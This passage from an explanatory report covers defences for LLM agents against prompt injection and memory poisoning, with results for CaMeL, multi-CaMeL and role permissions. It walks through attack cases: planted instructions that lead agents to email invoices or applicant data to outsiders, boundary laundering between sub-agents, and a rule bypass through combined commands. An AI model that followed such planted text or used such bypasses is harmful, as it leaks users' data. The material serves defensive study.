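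In these tests, AM-Sentry made the assistant's answers only slightly worse. With the A-MEM design, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the answers with reference answers generally fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the stricter settings, though the drop seemed larger with ExpeL. The results are promising but probably optimistic, because the attackers did not adapt to AM-Sentry and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

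If a false memory gets in anyway, the system needs a way to remove it. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack is simple, but it also deletes everything genuine the agent has learned since. Deleting only the false entry may not be enough, because other entries and skills can still contain its content. For a precise rollback, the system would have to record which entries each summary, fact and skill came from. It could then delete both the copying preference from May and the June record of following it. Neither Torres and colleagues nor Dash and colleagues measured how well a rollback works.

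### Controls on tools

The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the access its task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Access to a typical mail account lets an agent read, send and delete emails, but an agent that files invoices needs only to read emails and save attachments in one folder. If the developer grants only that access, an agent that obeys an injection can't email copies of the invoices to anyone.

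A sandbox limits the files and network connections that programs run by the agent can use. Some coding agents also check each command against a list of rules. Zhou and colleagues consider this brittle, because many different commands can do the same thing. In March 2026, for example, a fault in Claude Code let some combined commands bypass the rules because the software checked only their first part.

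Limiting access to the files themselves is more reliable. In a version of ELBA built for this purpose, a program can use a file only if the program has a token for the folder that contains it. The program can pass on a token for part of that folder, but can't create one for anything outside it. The token resembles the capability that Hardy proposed as a remedy for the confused deputy.

Web access needs its own limits, because an agent can leak private data by including it in a web address it opens. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses from a trusted source, and none the agent has constructed. Email can be limited in a similar way, with a list of approved recipients. The invoice agent could write to the accountant and to known suppliers, but not to an unfamiliar email address in an attachment.

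Such a list is less useful if the attacker is already on it. A dishonest supplier could ask the agent to send copies to its usual address, which has to be on the list for ordinary correspondence. A trusted web service can also pass data on to someone else, as EchoLeak and ReLeak showed.

### Controls on sub-agents

Securing each agent separately doesn't necessarily secure the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to also email the data to an outside address.

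The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its brief to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole brief as the user's request and added the outside email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that, under broad assumptions about what users may ask for, any system of several such agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

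Multi-CaMeL divides an orchestrator's brief to a sub-agent into two parts, instructions and outside data. The instructions can't contain anything derived from a tool result. The outside data travels separately, with its labels, and the sub-agent's planning model can't read it. In the invoice example, the orchestrator could tell a sub-agent to file the enclosed documents, but the false line would stay in the data.

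In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2% may understate the problem, because AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to exploit this weakness. Separate protection was enough against some other attacks. It stopped OMNI-LEAK in all five trials, because that attack requires the database agent to add a step to its own plan.

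Cai and colleagues propose three controls for agents that create sub-agents as they work. The simplest is a fixed list of permissions. When a parent creates a sub-agent, the harness records which tools the sub-agent's role may use, then checks every call against that list. Nobody can change the list afterwards, and a parent can't grant a permission it lacks. A filing sub-agent without permission to send email can't leak invoices that way, even if its brief contains the false preference.

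Another control replaces a full copy of the parent's memory with a filtered one. The harness divides the memory into segments and gives each a sensitivity label. A sub-agent b receives

m(b) = {s in m(a) : ℓ(s) ⊑ ρ(b)}

Here m(a) is the parent's memory, ℓ(s) is the label of segment s, ρ(b) is the sub-agent's role, and ⊑ means that the role has clearance for the label. This check would keep the user's medical notes away from a sub-agent that files invoices. It is less useful against the false preference, which would probably have the same label as the genuine notes about invoices, because the labels record how sensitive the text is and not whether it is true.

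The last control is a log of changed and withdrawn content. Suppose the user has the false line removed from the parent's context after the parent has forked a sub-agent. The log records the removal. Before the sub-agent sends the copies, the harness checks the log and finds that the sub-agent is relying on withdrawn text. The harness should do this check because a fooled sub-agent might skip it. The log doesn't help if the email has already gone out or if no one has noticed the false line.

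Cai and colleagues use their formal model to argue for these controls but did not measure their effects. Paul and Nandy tested a different set of four controls on their six-agent system. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded by each route.

| Defence | User's message | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
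| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions for each role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked against every route of attack. Role permissions stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but 34% of the attacks through tool results still succeeded, presumably because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use.

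The low rate for signed messages calls for some caution. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true, so a fooled sub-agent can sign a false report. The attackers also used a fixed set of texts against older models. Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the rates in their table average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

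### A false account number

Suppose the invoice agent has all these kinds of control, and the user wants it to pay the bills as well as file them. One supplier's invoice includes the false preference for sending copies. Another invoice is for a genuine purchase, but someone has replaced the supplier's account number. The controls handle these two invoices differently.

| Control | False preference for sending copies | False account number |
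|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | The plan has no step for sending copies | The plan includes the payment |
| Labels on data | A policy can block private data from going to the new address | A policy that blocks the payment also blocks genuine ones |
| Memory provenance | A supplier has no say over the user's preferences | The supplier is the proper source |
| Limits on tools | The agent has no permission to email strangers | The agent needs permission to pay |
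| Sub-agent permissions | A filing sub-agent can't send email | A paying sub-agent can make the payment |

The false preference would have to get past several independent barriers, but the false account number gets past most of them because the agent is doing what the user asked, with the kind of data the user expected.

Randori's two failures were both of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attack replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues found that Randori blocks this attack if it can't endorse data, but then it can't pay genuine bills from a file. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, which Debenedetti and colleagues considered outside the scope of their defence.

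The system needs information from another source to catch the false number. It could compare the number with earlier payments to the same supplier and hold the payment if they differ. A new supplier has no earlier payments, so someone might have to telephone the supplier. Asking a person to confirm the payment would also help if the request showed that the account number had changed.

### Lost tasks, delay and labelling work

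Such defences may reduce task completion by more than the seven percentage points found in CaMeL's own evaluation. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that an orchestrator divides among four sub-agents. Even without data policies, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the restrictions seem to hinder stronger models less. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

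Data policies can reduce task completion much more. They cut the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed with GPT-5.2 from 67% to 38%. In the forced attacks on ELBA, Opus 4.8 completed 76% of tasks without the policies and 42% with them.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a policy that stops untrusted data from reaching a payment tool also stops the agent from paying a bill it has just read. But some of it comes from labels that are stricter than necessary, which *Sightline* (2026) calls label creep. For example, if an agent reads an untrusted web page and then writes a note using only the user's calendar, a cautious system still adds the page's label to the note because it can't confirm that the page had no influence. *Sightline* estimates which inputs affected a result and keeps only their labels. In its tests, this removed more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives,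 while keeping nearly all of those needed to catch attacks. Because it relies on an estimate, it loses some of the certainty that makes information-flow control attractive.

Delay appears to be a smaller problem, at least for simple checks. Paul and Nandy measured 3 milliseconds to sign a message and 12 to check its text. For a task with 15 messages between agents, this added 225 milliseconds to a total of 4.8 seconds, or 4.7%. The text check also flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. Defences that call a language model take longer, and AM-Sentry's strictest policy can need two such calls for each memory.

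Developers also have to do a lot of preparation. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before any tool has returned results, so a developer has to specify the exact format of each tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest task, done once for each set of tools. Deciding who may receive each kind of data is harder, because the answer depends on the user and can change. The filtered memory that Cai and colleagues propose needs a label for every segment, and they leave the accuracy of those labels to future work. An inaccurate label either withholds information the sub-agent needs, if it is too strict, or exposes private data, if it is too loose.

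When the harness blocks an action, it can request the user's approval so that the task can still continue. Zhou and colleagues note that strict rules can safely reduce these requests, because actions that satisfy the rules don't need approval. The invoice agent could then save files and pay known accounts by itself, and interrupt the user only when an account number or recipient is new.
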